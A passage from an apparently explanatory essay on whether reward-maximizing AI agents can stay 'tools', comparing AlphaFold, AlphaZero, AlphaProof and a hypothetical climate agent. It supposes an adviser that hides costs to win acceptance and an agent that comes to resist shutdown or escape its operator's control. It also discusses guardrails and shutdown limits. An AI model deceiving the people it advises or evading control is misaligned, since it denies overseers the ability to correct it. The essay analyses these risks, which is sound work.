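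Suppose a system advises a city on heating, and its proposal would cut emissions by 10 units a year. The city has a 30% chance of accepting the proposal if the system describes the costs plainly, and an 80% chance if it hides them.

| What the reward measures | Costs stated plainly | Costs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The cut that actually follows | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| The cut that would follow if the city accepted | 10 | 10 |

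Training favours the misleading description under the first reward, but hiding the costs brings no advantage under the second. The second reward usually requires a prediction, however, because nobody can measure the effect of a proposal that the city rejected. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on measured consequences, which are much closer to the first kind. If the adviser earns its reward by changing what a person decides, keeping that person in charge of the final decision therefore gives less protection than Karnofsky hoped.

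### An AI that only explains

Michael Cohen had argued that advanced agents would take control of their reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called "Scientist AI" that avoids this incentive. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both track uncertainty, so the system can give probabilities instead of committing to one explanation.

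Like AIXI, the design weighs many explanations of the evidence, but it stops at an answer instead of going on to choose an action. Its designers want to train it to estimate what is true, not to earn reward through the effects of its answers. In the heating example, it would estimate the emissions cut and the cost, and would gain nothing if the city agreed.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the risk was too high.

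The acceptable risk per action depends on how long the agent runs. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with a risk of serious harm of up to 1 in 10,000, and the agent takes one action an hour, each at that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm in a year is 1 − 0.9999^8,760, or about 58%. A limit that looks cautious for a single action would be reckless for an agent acting autonomously for years. The guardrail would have to account for the risk of whole plans and the total risk so far.

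The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it doesn't establish that such a system could match the abilities of agents. Somebody could also still make the small change that worried Karnofsky's critics, by repeatedly asking Scientist AI which action would best serve a goal and connecting the answer to a program that carries it out. Still, the design shows that a system can in principle understand a great deal without being rewarded for changing anything.

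### The case for compatibility

The best argument that a reward maximizer can be a tool is that "reward-maximizing" describes how a system chooses among its options, while "tool" describes its relation to people. If people set the task, can stop the system and use what it produces, it serves as their tool however hard it searches for a high score. That search makes it useful, as AlphaGo's move 37 showed.

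Silver and Sutton's reward network gives users an unusually direct way to shape an agent's goal. The user of their fitness assistant can change what earns reward by giving feedback, whereas the user of a chess program can't change what counts as winning. If such control works, an agent could pursue its reward single-mindedly and still do what its user wants.

### The case against

The best counterargument is that this control depends on features Silver and Sutton want to give up. They want agents that pursue goals for years, act independently and never stop learning, and each of these makes a particular kind of control harder.

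A long horizon makes an agent's results hard to judge. Silver and Sutton allow steps that are "detrimental in the short term" if they contribute to later success, so a supervisor who sees a bad result after six months can't easily tell whether it is an investment or a mistake. As the five-year calculation shows, an agent that plans for total reward also has more to lose from a shutdown the longer it expects to run.

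When an agent acts independently, people can't refuse an action before the agent takes it. Silver and Sutton hope for strategies "that might never occur to a human", but people can't specifically forbid a strategy they haven't thought of. They can only set general limits and hope that these cover it.

Continual learning undermines testing. Drexler's services are stable products, which developers can examine thoroughly before release. If an agent keeps learning while people use it, the version running a year later is not the one that passed the tests. Drexler relies on the separation between the training system and the agent it produces as a point of control, and warns that designers can merge the two, which they do deliberately when they build a lifelong learner.

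Developers could restore some control by making the agent stop every month unless somebody renews its permission, requiring approval for irreversible actions, or freezing its learning until a new version has passed its tests. Each measure would help, but would also remove some of the autonomy that Silver and Sutton consider necessary. They acknowledge that such agents require "a high bar of trust and responsibility".

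### Four systems compared

Four systems make the disagreement clearer. Three exist, and the fourth is the hypothetical science agent in Silver and Sutton's paper, whose reward depends on measured carbon dioxide levels.

| System | Who sets the goal | Where it acts | How long it runs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Developers set the training target, and a biologist chooses the protein | Nowhere: it only outputs a predicted shape | Seconds per protein | The user |
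| AlphaZero | The rules define winning, and developers choose the game | On a simulated board | One game at a time | Whoever runs the program |
| AlphaProof | People choose the problem | Inside proof software | Minutes to days per problem | Whoever runs the program |
| Carbon dioxide agent | A user states the goal, and a network turns it into a reward | Through advice to people, or directly through computers and equipment | Years | Its operator, as long as the agent stays within reach |

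AlphaFold is the clearest example of a tool. Hassabis told Manyika in their *Daedalus* conversation that it learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had determined over 30 to 40 years. It was trained by supervised learning, and it doesn't choose actions or receive a reward for what happens after a prediction. In about a year, DeepMind used it to predict the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science, without needing an agent.

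AlphaFold is also a partial answer to Yudkowsky's objection. A biologist may be unable to follow the network's reasoning, but can measure the protein in a laboratory and compare the result with the prediction. The measurement is slow and costly, so nobody can check all 200 million predictions, but a researcher can check one before relying on it. Gwern's argument about learning applies indirectly, because AlphaFold could learn from a fixed dataset after people had spent decades running the experiments that produced it.

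AlphaZero maximizes reward and chooses its own actions, but it is easy to control because those actions are moves on a simulated board. No sequence of legal chess moves will buy more computers or stop somebody from closing the program. These limits come from the environment, so they hold even if the program has learned something strange.

AlphaProof searches for proofs in ways that Silver and Sutton call "quite different" from those of human mathematicians. Its users don't need to understand or trust the search, because the proof checker Lean verifies every step of the proof. This check is a better safeguard than a readable explanation, which could be persuasive but wrong. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so somebody still has to read the statement.

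The carbon dioxide agent would have none of these protections. The atmosphere is not a closed game, no program can certify a climate plan, and the job has no natural end. Drexler's argument about limited jobs doesn't cover it either, because it excludes goals that aim to optimize the world. He would presumably divide the problem into smaller jobs, such as designing a better material for capturing carbon, and let people decide how to combine the results.

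### Where the word stops fitting

Whether this agent is a tool depends largely on which version Silver and Sutton build, and their description allows more than one. They introduce it as an agent that analyses observations, runs simulations and suggests experiments or interventions. Elsewhere they write of science agents that conduct experiments autonomously.

If the agent only makes suggestions, it is still a "tool" in the sense that people stay in control, although rewarding it for measured results would give it a reason to mislead them. The same is true if it acts only after a person understands and approves each step. The word stops fitting in this sense when the agent carries out its own plans in the open world for long periods, because people could then stay in control only if their monitoring, limits and shutdown procedures worked. People control AlphaZero because it acts only within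 a game, but they would have to keep working to control an independent climate agent. If that agent also learned as it went, controlling it one year would be weaker evidence that they could control it the next.

Switching the agent off wouldn't undo what it had done. If it had signed contracts or taken over the running of a power grid, people might find a sudden stop worse than letting it continue, so an operator could have a working switch but be unable to use it in practice.

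If a tool is something with no goals of its own, even AlphaZero may not be one, because it selects every move in order to win. AlphaZero still qualifies if "its own" means a goal that nobody assigned. The carbon dioxide agent would qualify only if it had learned the goal its user intended, and agents sometimes learn a different one. In a board game, such an error leads to lost games, but an agent that acts for years could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

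The agent might serve human purposes throughout, so it could still be a tool in that sense after it had stopped being one in the others. Whether the agent's own interests would matter is a separate question that the table does not settle. The kind of succession Sutton expects would end the tool relationship altogether, but an agent could escape its operator's control long before that.

### A tool as an aim

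Hassabis could reply that he is recommending how people should build AGI, not describing what reward-maximizing agents are like. His advice at Stanford to build the first systems as "intelligent tools" supports this reading. An example of an agent that wouldn't be a tool then doesn't refute him, because recommending that people build tools doesn't imply that every agent would be one.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* objects that engineers can't make AI systems docile tools "just because they wish it so", and that systems trained to be more effective tend to become more driven and agent-like. This is a fair objection to treating the aim as a guarantee, but a weaker one to the aim itself, since AlphaFold and AlphaProof show that engineers can build very capable systems that people can easily stop and whose work they can check.

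The aim has to rule out some systems, though, or it would fit any system that its developers hoped to control. Taken seriously, it would count against agents that act for years without approval, and against learning that changes an agent faster than anyone can test it. Hassabis told Manyika that today's language models fall short of AGI partly because "they don't continually learn", and that this would have to change before a system could pass his test. So by his own standard, AGI must have one of the abilities that make a tool hardest to control. He could reconcile continual learning with control by having the system learn in stages, with tests before each new version is used. This would give up some of the speed and independence that Silver and Sutton want, and competitors who skipped the tests would have the advantage that Gwern describes.
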